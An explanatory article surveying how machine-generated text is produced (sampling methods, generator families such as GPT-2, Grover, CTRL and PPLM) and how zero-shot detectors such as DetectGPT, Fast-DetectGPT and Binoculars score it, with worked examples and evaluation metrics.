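# Zero-shot and finetuned detectors of machine-generated text across generator families

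## What are these generators, and what does it mean to detect their text?

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a neural network that estimates which word is likely to come next, and a program can write whole articles by repeatedly picking a next word from those estimates. Detection became a research field of its own around 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented a model called GPT-2 and said the company would hold back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

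Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, want a detector to be accurate, to need few examples from the attacker's model, to give reasons that people can understand, and to withstand deliberate evasion. They also want it to generalise to text from unseen models and settings, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty.

Most published detectors are either zero-shot or finetuned. A zero-shot detector computes a score for a text from a language model's probabilities and compares the score with a threshold. A finetuned detector is a pretrained language model trained further on texts labelled "human" or "machine" so that it can classify new ones. Either kind can do well on one generator and badly on another because generators produce text in different ways.

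### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

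$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model that generates text left to right in this way is called autoregressive, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make human-written training text as probable as possible. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the text's tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

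A separate rule, called the sampling method, determines which token to pick. A generator is therefore a language model together with its sampling settings. A generator family is a set of generators that share an architecture and a training recipe.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses the capital of Australia as an example. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Sydney, Melbourne and other cities. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities and a vocabulary of only six tokens.

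| Next token | Pure sampling | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.588 | 0.777 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.235 | 0.124 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| Perth | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Brisbane | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Darwin | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Pure sampling draws from the model's unmodified distribution, so one answer in fifty is Darwin. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, it keeps Canberra and Sydney, whose probabilities total 0.70, and divides each by 0.70 so they sum to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p. Here the running total is 0.50, 0.70, then 0.85, so it stops at Melbourne and divides the three probabilities by 0.85.

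The last column shows temperature, which reshapes the distribution without cutting anything off. The network first computes a raw score $s_i$ for each token, and the probabilities follow from

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

At temperature T = 1, the generator samples from the model's own distribution. Setting T = 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

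Top-k and top-p look similar in the table, but they behave differently as the model's confidence changes. After "the United", a model might assign a probability of 0.95 to "States". Top-p at 0.8 then keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 2 also keeps a second one. In an open context, where a thousand words could plausibly follow, top-p keeps hundreds, while top-k still keeps only k. The main criticism of top-k in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) is that it ignores how spread out the distribution is.

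*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, reports that methods that search for the most probable text produce prose that is bland, incoherent or repetitive. It also reports a problem with sampling from the full distribution, which has an "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens. Even a small tail matters because generating a text takes many steps. If the implausible tokens together hold 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage drawn by pure sampling will contain four of them on average, and only about one passage in 57 will contain none.

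*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why discarding low-probability tokens helps. A trained model can assign a little probability to tokens that could never follow in real language. The paper proves that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability. But a threshold also discards rare words that people do use.

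That trade-off matters for detection because both sides of it leave traces in the text, as *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) explains. A model learns from human text but generates from its own output, so small errors feed later ones and the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. This is called exposure bias. Truncating the distribution reduces the drift but leaves a different trace for a detector to find, since certain tokens never appear. If a generator matched the distribution of human text exactly, no detector could identify its output from the words alone, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) points out.

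### Five families of generators

Most of the early experiments on detection used text from five families of models released in 2019 and 2020. Current models write much better. All five families use the transformer, a network design whose "attention" layers let each position in a text draw on the positions before it. They differ in their training text, in what the user supplies, and in whether anything alters the model's output probabilities. The sampling column follows the survey by Jawahar and colleagues and the original papers.

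| Family | Developer | Parameters | Training text | The user supplies | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | WebText, 40 GB of web pages | an opening | top-k |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | eight sizes, 125M to 175B | web pages, books, Wikipedia | an opening, often with examples | top-p |
| Grover | University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI | 124M, 355M, 1.5B | RealNews, 120 GB of news | some of: domain, date, authors, headline | top-p |
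| CTRL | Salesforce | 1.63B | 140 GB from many domains | a control code, with or without an opening | near-greedy, with a repetition penalty |
| PPLM | Uber AI and partners | GPT-2 355M plus a tiny attribute model | none for the language model beyond GPT-2's | an opening and a topic or sentiment | top-k, k = 10 |

GPT-2 is the plainest case: it continues whatever text it receives. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted varied web text of decent quality without paying anyone to filter it. They collected pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, provided that the post had earned at least three "karma" points. After they had removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, slightly over 8 million documents remained. The model can take in 1,024 tokens at once. (Their paper gives the four sizes as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million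 parameters. OpenAI's later report counts the same models as in the table, and both sets of numbers circulate.)

GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), keeps this architecture almost unchanged, apart from a sparser attention pattern in alternating layers. Its biggest version has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the biggest GPT-2. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, down to 570 gigabytes, which made up 60% of the training mix. An expanded WebText contributed 22%, and English Wikipedia and two collections of books made up the rest. GPT-3 also continues a prompt, but the prompt can be long. To produce fake news articles, Brown and colleagues gave it three earlier articles and then the title of the one they wanted. Giving GPT-3 only a headline is a rather different set-up,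 even though the network is the same.

Grover writes news. Zellers and colleagues took over GPT-2's architecture and trained it on articles from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexes, published between December 2016 and March 2019. An article in their scheme has five parts, and the model learns their joint probability:

$$p(\text{domain},\ \text{date},\ \text{authors},\ \text{headline},\ \text{body})$$

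A user fills in any of the fields. The program puts them in the fixed order above, marks where each begins and ends, appends the marker that opens the missing field, and samples until the marker that closes it appears. For example, a user can have Grover write the body from a headline and a date, then generate an author to match, then replace the original headline with a more convincing one. To train the model to work with incomplete information, Zellers and colleagues dropped individual fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time.

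Zellers and colleagues found that supplying the metadata lowered Grover's perplexity on real articles by 0.6 to 0.9 points, so a detector that has only an article's body computes slightly different probabilities from those Grover used to write it. GPT-2 models of the same size and architecture had perplexities more than 5 points higher than Grover's on the same news articles. Zellers and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's more mixed training text may be the cause. Two models can share an architecture and still assign different probabilities to the same text, so the definition of a family should include the training recipe.

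Keskar and colleagues made CTRL steerable by starting every training sequence with a control code that names its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learns $p(x\mid c)$, the probability of a text given its code. Given the opening "A knife", it writes a scene with screaming under the code Horror and a positive review with a rating of 4.0 under Reviews. A web address can also serve as a code, even an invented one, because many training documents included their addresses.

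CTRL also has an unusual sampling method. Keskar and colleagues argue that random sampling can pick a wrong token even when the model ranks the right one first, as with Canberra for the capital of Australia. They prefer to take the top token nearly every time and prevent loops by dividing the raw score of any token already used by about 1.2. Text produced this way should contain few surprising tokens and unusually few repeated ones, a combination that neither top-k nor top-p would give.

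PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Model, trains no language model at all. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, leave GPT-2's parameters untouched and interfere with its internal state while it writes. The target is a text $x$ that has some attribute $a$, such as being about politics or sounding positive. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$$

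GPT-2 provides $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$, and a small attribute model provides $p(a\mid x)$, the probability that $x$ has attribute $a$. The attribute model can be as simple as a list of topic words, which has no trained parameters, or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters.

For each new token the procedure runs as follows. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and its attention layers store a record of it, the activations $H_t$. The attribute model estimates how well the passage fits the attribute. The program then works backwards to find how $H_t$ would have to change to raise that estimate, and adds a small correction $\Delta H_t$ in that direction:

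$$\Delta H_t^{\text{new}}=\Delta H_t+\frac{\alpha}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}}\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the correction raises the logarithm of the attribute model's estimate fastest. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the formula normalises the gradient. After three to ten such steps, GPT-2 computes a new next-token distribution from the corrected activations, and the program samples from it. On their own, the corrections push the text towards gibberish that the attribute model scores highly, so Dathathri and colleagues penalise distance from GPT-2's original distribution and blend the steered probabilities with the unsteered ones before sampling. Unless the steering strength is zero, which gives plain GPT-2, GPT-2's own probabilities describe the text only approximately.

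The benchmarks include a few more models. Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *TURINGBENCH*, a collection that sets human news articles against the output of nineteen generators, use all five families, GPT-2's predecessor GPT-1, and four others:

- XLNet, from Google, learns from context on both sides of a token while still predicting one token at a time.
- XLM is Facebook's cross-lingual model, of which the benchmark uses only the English version.
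- Transformer-XL, also from Google, aims to keep long texts coherent by learning dependencies over longer stretches.
- The two FAIR models are English language models that Facebook's AI research lab built for its entries in the 2019 and 2020 WMT machine-translation competitions.

Some of these generators write so oddly that their text stands out without sophisticated statistics. In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (Uchendu, Le and colleagues, 2020), the forerunner of that benchmark, the XLM texts average 441 words in about four sentences, while the human articles average 432 words in about 27. A high score against XLM is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work against GPT-3.

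### Three ways to build a detector

Formally, a detector's task is to determine authorship. In their 2023 survey *Attribution and Obfuscation of Neural Text Authorship*, Uchendu, Le and Lee treat detection as ordinary authorship attribution with only two candidates, human and machine.

Solaiman and colleagues, writing for OpenAI when it released the largest GPT-2, sorted existing detection methods into three groups that are still used. Simple classifiers are trained from scratch on labelled examples. OpenAI's was a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, over the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Zero-shot detectors use the probabilities that a pretrained generative model assigns to the text, with no further training. Finetuned detectors also start from a pretrained language model, but train it further on labelled examples.

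Finetuned detectors are pretrained models trained further on labelled data, whichever model they start from. OpenAI's description of this group, finetuning a language model to "detect itself", is too narrow. The detector that OpenAI released with the report is based on RoBERTa, which does not generate text and shares neither its architecture nor its tokenizer with GPT-2.

The boundary of zero-shot detection is also unclear, because a score needs a threshold, and setting one can require sample texts. Jawahar and colleagues describe OpenAI's zero-shot baseline as calling a text machine-generated if its likelihood is closer to the average for machine texts than to the average for human ones. Computing those averages takes samples of both kinds, even though no network is trained. A threshold fitted to one generator's output can be wrong for another's.

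### What "zero-shot" means, and to whom

The term "zero-shot" is confusing in this literature because it was borrowed from elsewhere and has been used in different senses. Radford and colleagues use it for GPT-2 performing a task, such as translation, without any training on that task. Brown and colleagues use it more narrowly for GPT-3, to mean that the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. A one-shot prompt contains one example, and a few-shot prompt typically contains 10 to 100. They note in a footnote that the older phrase "zero-shot transfer" was ambiguous because it could cover prompts with many examples. In their sense, asking a chatbot whether a passage looks machine-written would be zero-shot detection, even though it doesn't involve setting a threshold on a probability.

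In the detection literature, "zero-shot" usually means what it does in OpenAI's three-way division, which is scoring text from token probabilities without training a classifier on human and machine texts. But the same OpenAI report also uses the phrase "zero-shot detection capability" for Grover when describing how Grover's detector handled text from GPT-2 models that others had finetuned on extremist writing. Grover's detector is a classifier trained on thousands of labelled articles, though none came from those generators. "Off-the-shelf use" is a clearer name for running a finetuned detector on a new generator without retraining it.

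Whether a detector is zero-shot or finetuned affects how to interpret its failures. When a zero-shot detector fails on a new generator, the problem is in the score, the threshold, or the scoring model (the language model whose probabilities the detector uses, which need not be the generator). A finetuned detector that fails when used off the shelf probably learned patterns in the old generator's text that are missing from the new one's. If a paper calls both failures "zero-shot", readers can't tell which one occurred.

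### Reading a detector's score

The commonest figure in the older papers is F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-generated, with recall, the share of machine-generated texts that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a detector that labels every text "machine". On 100 human and 100 machine texts, this detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 1/1.5, or 0.667. F1 can also be computed with "human" as the class to find. The detector finds no human texts, so it scores 0 on that class and averages 0.333 over the two.

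| Strategy on a balanced set | F1, machine class | F1, human class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "machine" | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Always "human" | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So an F1 of 0.6 is worse than that of a detector that labels every text as machine-generated under one convention, and better than random guessing under the other. Papers do not always state which convention they use.

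Even when the convention is known, detectors with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. *OpenTuringBench* (2025), a benchmark that draws its machine texts from open models, tests detectors on text from a model that was not in their training data. In this test, a zero-shot detector based on entropy (how spread out the next-token distribution is) gets an F1 of 0.680, with precision 0.516 and recall 0.999. A detector that labelled every text as machine-written would score almost the same. Another detector, listed as GPT-D, gets an F1 of 0.705, with precision 0.804 and recall 0.628. It misses more than a third of the machine texts, but about 80% of the texts it flags are machine-written, compared with about 52% for the entropy detector.

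F1 also depends on the chosen threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score human texts higher than machine texts. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

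Even so, a teacher who wants to accuse none of the three human writers has to set the threshold above 0.8, and then catches only one machine text in three. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate captures this by measuring the share of machine texts a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag a chosen share of human texts, say 1%. This is the most useful of the three figures for anyone who acts on individual verdicts, because it first fixes the rate of the most harmful error.

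A low false positive rate is still no guarantee that most accusations are right. That depends on the base rate, the share of machine texts in the pool. Take 10,000 texts of which 1%, or 100, are machine-generated, and a detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 90 machine texts. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 human texts, which is 99 people. More than half of its accusations are false. On a balanced test set of the same size the identical detector would flag 4,500 machine texts and 50 human ones, and its precision would be close to 99%. In general, with base rate $\pi$,

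$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. To make nine accusations in ten correct in the first pool, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand. Benchmarks that contain as many machine texts as human ones cannot show this problem, since it appears only when machine text is scarce.

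Judging an account or a network is easier than judging a single text. Solaiman and colleagues report that Grover's detector flagged only a small percentage of the finetuned GPT-2 texts but almost never flagged a human one. They argue that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from a single source would then be grounds for suspicion. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest author of 1,000 posts should get about one flag, so ten or twenty would be suspicious. With a rate of 1%, the same author should expect ten. The argument also depends on false alarms being random, which is doubtful because a writer whose style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again.

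## How does a zero-shot detector work?

Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to turn a scoring model's token probabilities into a single score. Most of the later methods fix a weakness in an earlier one.

One small example can illustrate nearly all of them. The text begins with "The" and continues as shown in the table. The probabilities are invented powers of one half, chosen so that their base-2 logarithms are whole numbers.

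| Next token | Invented probabilities at this position | Rank of the token | log₂ of its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | dog 1/2, rain 1/4, bus 1/8, king 1/8 | 2 | −2 |
| fell | fell 1/2, stopped 1/4, began 1/4 | 1 | −1 |
| all | on 1/2, all 1/4, hard 1/8, softly 1/8 | 2 | −2 |
| night | night 1/2, day 1/4, week 1/8, August 1/16, year 1/32, spring 1/32 | 1 | −1 |

Another writer ends the same sentence with "August", which has probability 1/16, rank 4 and logarithm −4.

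### Likelihood, rank and entropy

The simplest score is the mean log-likelihood, where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$:

$$\ell(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

This score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. "The rain fell all night" scores −6/4 = −1.5, and the version with "August" scores −9/4 = −2.25. With a threshold at −2, the detector labels the first machine-generated and the second human, on the assumption that generators pick likely tokens more often than people do.

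Solaiman and colleagues tested a version of this at OpenAI in 2019. They put a threshold on a text's total probability under the 1.5B GPT-2, which classified top-k 40 text with 83 to 85% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Even their simple word-count classifier, which was trained on labelled examples, reached 93 to 97% on top-k 40 text. When they finetuned the generator on Amazon reviews and kept the original GPT-2 as the scoring model, the threshold's accuracy fell to 76%.

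Rank uses only the token's place in the model's ordering, not the size of its probability. The mean rank is 1.5 for "night" and 2.25 for "August". These digits match the log-likelihoods only because the invented probabilities halve with each rank. Mean rank is sensitive to outliers, since one token at rank 20,000 in a 200-token text adds 100 to the average. Taking the natural logarithm of each rank first reduces that token's contribution to about 0.05.

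Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is at each position:

$$H_i=-\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{<i})\log p(w\mid x_{<i})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, so both versions of the example have the same entropy, an average of 1.73 bits per token. A word choice affects this score only by changing the predictions that come after it. Studies also disagree on whether low or high entropy indicates machine text. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, expected generated text to produce low entropy because the scoring model would be overly confident in its predictions. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, found that high entropy went with machine text more often than not, but even when they treated high entropy as the sign of machine text, their average AUC was only 0.57 on news and 0.38 on stories.

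GLTR, short for Giant Language model Test Room, displays these quantities to a human reader. It colours a token green if it ranks in the model's top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000, and purple beyond that. A sample from the 1.5B GPT-2, scored with the smallest GPT-2, had no purple tokens and very few red ones. Words outside the top 100 appeared 2.41 times as often in human text as in generated text. In a test with 35 students, the colours raised accuracy at detecting generated text from 54% to 72%.

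Gehrmann and colleagues also tested the bands as an automatic detector, using 50 texts from each of three human and three machine sources. They trained a logistic regression on the share of tokens in each band for texts from four of the sources, then tested it on the other two. The bands gave an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability and 0.63 for word counts. The regression isn't zero-shot because it learns from labelled texts, although the coloured display needs no labels. Both rely on the assumption that generators draw their tokens from the most probable candidates.

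### DetectGPT: compare the text with its own rewrites

A text's raw likelihood depends on its subject as well as its writer. An article full of rare names has improbable tokens whether a person or a model wrote it. DetectGPT deals with this by comparing the text's likelihood with that of slightly altered copies, which share its subject and most of its words.

The procedure masks randomly chosen two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone. T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, supplies replacements. After about a hundred such rewrites $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_k$, the detector computes

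$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde x_j)$$

and divides by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities, which adds around 0.02 to the AUC. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesise that a generator's own text sits near a peak of its log-probability, so that almost any rewrite lowers it. Rewriting human text moves the log-probability up about as readily as down.

The paper's title speaks of curvature, and the connection takes one step of calculus. Let $f$ be the log-probability, and let $z$ be a small random displacement that is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, with independent components of variance 1. Expand $f(x+z)$ to second order and average over $z$. The slope terms cancel, which leaves

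$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(x+z)\approx-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_f(x)$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A large drop means that the function bends sharply downward around the text. Words are not points in a continuous space, so Mitchell and colleagues treat T5's rewrites as small steps in a space of meanings. Their evidence for this reading is that bigger gap-filling models improve detection, while random replacement words work poorly.

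Mitchell et al. then compared DetectGPT with RoBERTa detectors that OpenAI had finetuned on GPT-2 output. On English news, the finetuned detectors did as well as DetectGPT or better. They did much worse on medical answers and failed altogether on German news, while DetectGPT was mostly unaffected by the change of language. The table gives AUCs for two 175-billion-parameter generators, GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo.

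| Text type | GPT-3, RoBERTa-large | GPT-3, DetectGPT | Jurassic-2, RoBERTa-large | Jurassic-2, DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| News | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Stories | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The averages are close, at 0.82 and 0.83, but the finetuned detector does better on news and stories and much worse on medicine. DetectGPT also had the advantage of using probabilities from the generators themselves, obtained through their developers' paid services.

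### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: compare each token with its alternatives

A hundred rewrites mean a hundred more runs of the scoring model. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewrites with something the model has already computed, namely the probabilities of the tokens that could have stood at each position. Let $p$ be the scoring model and $q$ a second model that proposes alternatives (it can be the same one). The expected log-probability of an alternative at position $i$, and its variance, are

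$$\mu_i=\sum_w q(w\mid x_{<i})\log p(w\mid x_{<i}),\qquad \sigma_i^2=\sum_w q(w\mid x_{<i})\log^2 p(w\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i^2$$

and the score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\sum_i\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\sum_i\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}$$

In the worked example, let $q$ equal $p$. At the first position, $\mu_1$ is ½(−1) + ¼(−2) + ⅛(−3) + ⅛(−3) = −1.75. The other three positions give −1.5, −1.75 and −1.9375, for a total of −6.9375. The variances are 0.6875, 0.25, 0.6875 and 1.4336, which sum to 3.0586, whose square root is 1.749. So "The rain fell all night" scores (−6 + 6.9375)/1.749 = 0.54, and "The rain fell all August" scores (−9 + 6.9375)/1.749 = −1.18. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect these scores because it cancels out in the division.

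Four tokens are far too few to judge whether a machine wrote the text. If the "night" pattern repeated fifty times, the numerator would grow by a factor of 50 but the denominator only by √50, so the score would reach 3.8. Bao and colleagues report that machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts near 0.

When one model fills both roles, the numerator is log-likelihood plus entropy. Neither works very well alone, but together they measure whether the tokens were more likely than expected in their context. Text drawn from the scoring model by pure sampling should average zero, because $\mu_i$ is the average over such draws. A text scores well above zero only if it favours likely tokens more than pure sampling would.

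Bao and colleagues compared the older scores with their own on text from five generators: GPT-2, Facebook's OPT-2.7B, and GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX from the research group EleutherAI. The table shows average AUCs.

| Score | Scoring model | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | the generator | 0.567 | 0.564 | 0.383 |
| Mean log-likelihood | the generator | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.945 |
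| Log-rank | the generator | 0.861 | 0.875 | 0.962 |
| DetectGPT | the generator | 0.969 | 0.919 | 0.978 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | the generator | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| DetectGPT | always GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.910 | 0.803 | 0.909 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | always GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.950 | 0.971 | 0.982 |

Fast-DetectGPT was also about 340 times faster. The news texts took it four minutes, against 22 hours for DetectGPT.

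Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, arrived at a close relative from a different problem. Ask a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the answer will contain words that rarely meet. Given the prompt, they are unsurprising. But the detector never receives the prompt, so the text has high perplexity and looks human. (Gehrmann and colleagues had already flagged hidden prompts as a possible limitation in 2019.) Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity by its log-cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model on the same text:

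$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_w q(w\mid x_{<i})\log p(w\mid x_{<i})}$$

The denominator is Fast-DetectGPT's $\mu_i$, averaged and with the sign changed. Binoculars divides by this baseline, whereas Fast-DetectGPT subtracts it. By default, $q$ is Falcon-7B, an open model, and $p$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct, its instruction-tuned version. The two models must share a tokenizer. Binoculars classifies text as machine-generated if its score is below 0.901. With one model in both roles, the example gives 6/6.9375 = 0.86 for "night" and 9/6.9375 = 1.30 for "August".

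A GPT-4 passage about a capybara scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-generated despite its high perplexity. Binoculars can also mistake famous human-written texts for machine output. The US Constitution scored 0.76 because it appears so often in training data that language models predict it almost word for word, and Binoculars misclassified 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested.

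### When the scoring model is not the generator

All these scores work best when the detector has access to the generator's own probabilities, which it usually doesn't in practice. Mitchell and colleagues tested every pairing of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J as generator and scoring model, and DetectGPT did best when the two matched. The last two rows of the table above show the loss from using a fixed scoring model. They understate it because that model, GPT-Neo, is also one of the five generators.

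The loss in accuracy from scoring with a different model also varies widely by generator. Scoring with GPT-Neo instead of the generator lowers Fast-DetectGPT's AUC from 0.993 to 0.974 on news text from GPT-2, but from 0.947 to 0.731 on news text from Llama-13B. Bao and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo's training text overlaps too little with Llama's. DetectGPT also stops matching the finetuned detectors when it scores with GPT-Neo. Its average AUC on GPT-3 text drops from 0.85 with GPT-3's own probabilities to 0.78, below RoBERTa-large's 0.84.

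*Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024) found that a scoring model as large and capable as the suspected generator is often the wrong choice. The study tested 23 scoring models, from 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on text from 16 generators that ranged from a shrunken GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each generator continued the first 20 tokens of human passages from Wikipedia and a story forum, and each test pool held 300 human and 300 machine texts. The table compares the smallest and largest OPT models, using DetectGPT's curvature score and plain log-likelihood.

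| Generator | Curvature, OPT-125M | Curvature, OPT-6.7B | Likelihood, OPT-125M | Likelihood, OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| OPT-125M | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Mean of all 16 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the pattern to how scores vary with model size. Scoring models gave high likelihood and curvature to text from generators of their own size or larger, and lower values to text from smaller ones. A large model also fits human writing better, which raises the human scores and narrows the gap. Together, these effects can rank human text above machine text, as in the 0.33 for OPT-6.7B on text from a smaller OPT model. Few generators are smaller than a small model, so it works on more of them.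 Among the Pythia models, which EleutherAI released with snapshots from throughout training, the final snapshot was consistently the worst detector. The researchers guess that a half-trained model has not yet fitted its training text so tightly, and so gives a wider range of text the high scores it gives its own output.

The title's claim depends on the detection method and the generator. With plain likelihood, the two OPT models detect GPT-4 and ChatGPT text equally well, and nearly all of the small model's lead comes from generators too small for anyone to use for essay writing today. With curvature, the small model does detect GPT-4 text better. A small scoring model is therefore a sound choice for DetectGPT, but it makes little difference to a likelihood threshold aimed at large generators.

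### The threshold also depends on the generator

Mitchell and colleagues found that a DetectGPT threshold slightly below 0.1 separated human from machine text across several subjects, in an experiment where GPT-Neo generated all the machine text. Hans and colleagues set Binoculars' threshold at 0.901 by maximising accuracy on labelled human texts and machine texts from ChatGPT, LLaMA and Falcon.

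That threshold caught about 90% of the GPT-4 answers in Open Orca, a public collection of chatbot responses. In March 2024, Hans and colleagues sent prompts from the same collection to the version of GPT-4 available at the time and to Google's Gemini Pro. Although nobody had tried to evade detection, Binoculars missed 58% of GPT-4's answers, compared with 3% of Gemini's.

The choice of scoring models can also hurt detection at low false positive rates without showing up in the AUC. In one comparison, a pair of Llama models had an AUC of 0.997 but caught only 0.3% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

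### What instruction tuning changes

Most people now use instruction-tuned language models. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further to carry out requests, often using human ratings of its answers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that this also changes the model's linguistic profile.

Early results suggested that tuning made text easier to detect. Using plain likelihood with GPT-Neo as the scoring model, Bao and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.75 on GPT-3, a base model, and 0.94 on ChatGPT. They speculate that tuning skews a model toward high-probability tokens, which these scores pick up. But they also sampled ChatGPT at temperature 0.8, which has the same effect, so the higher AUC could come from tuning, temperature or both.

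*SPADE* (2026) provides better evidence that base models are harder to detect, since it compares tuned and base versions of the same models. Its detector averaged an AUC of 0.94 on the tuned versions of Cohere, Mistral and MPT models and 0.78 on the base versions. That detector was trained, so the result applies to zero-shot scores only by analogy.

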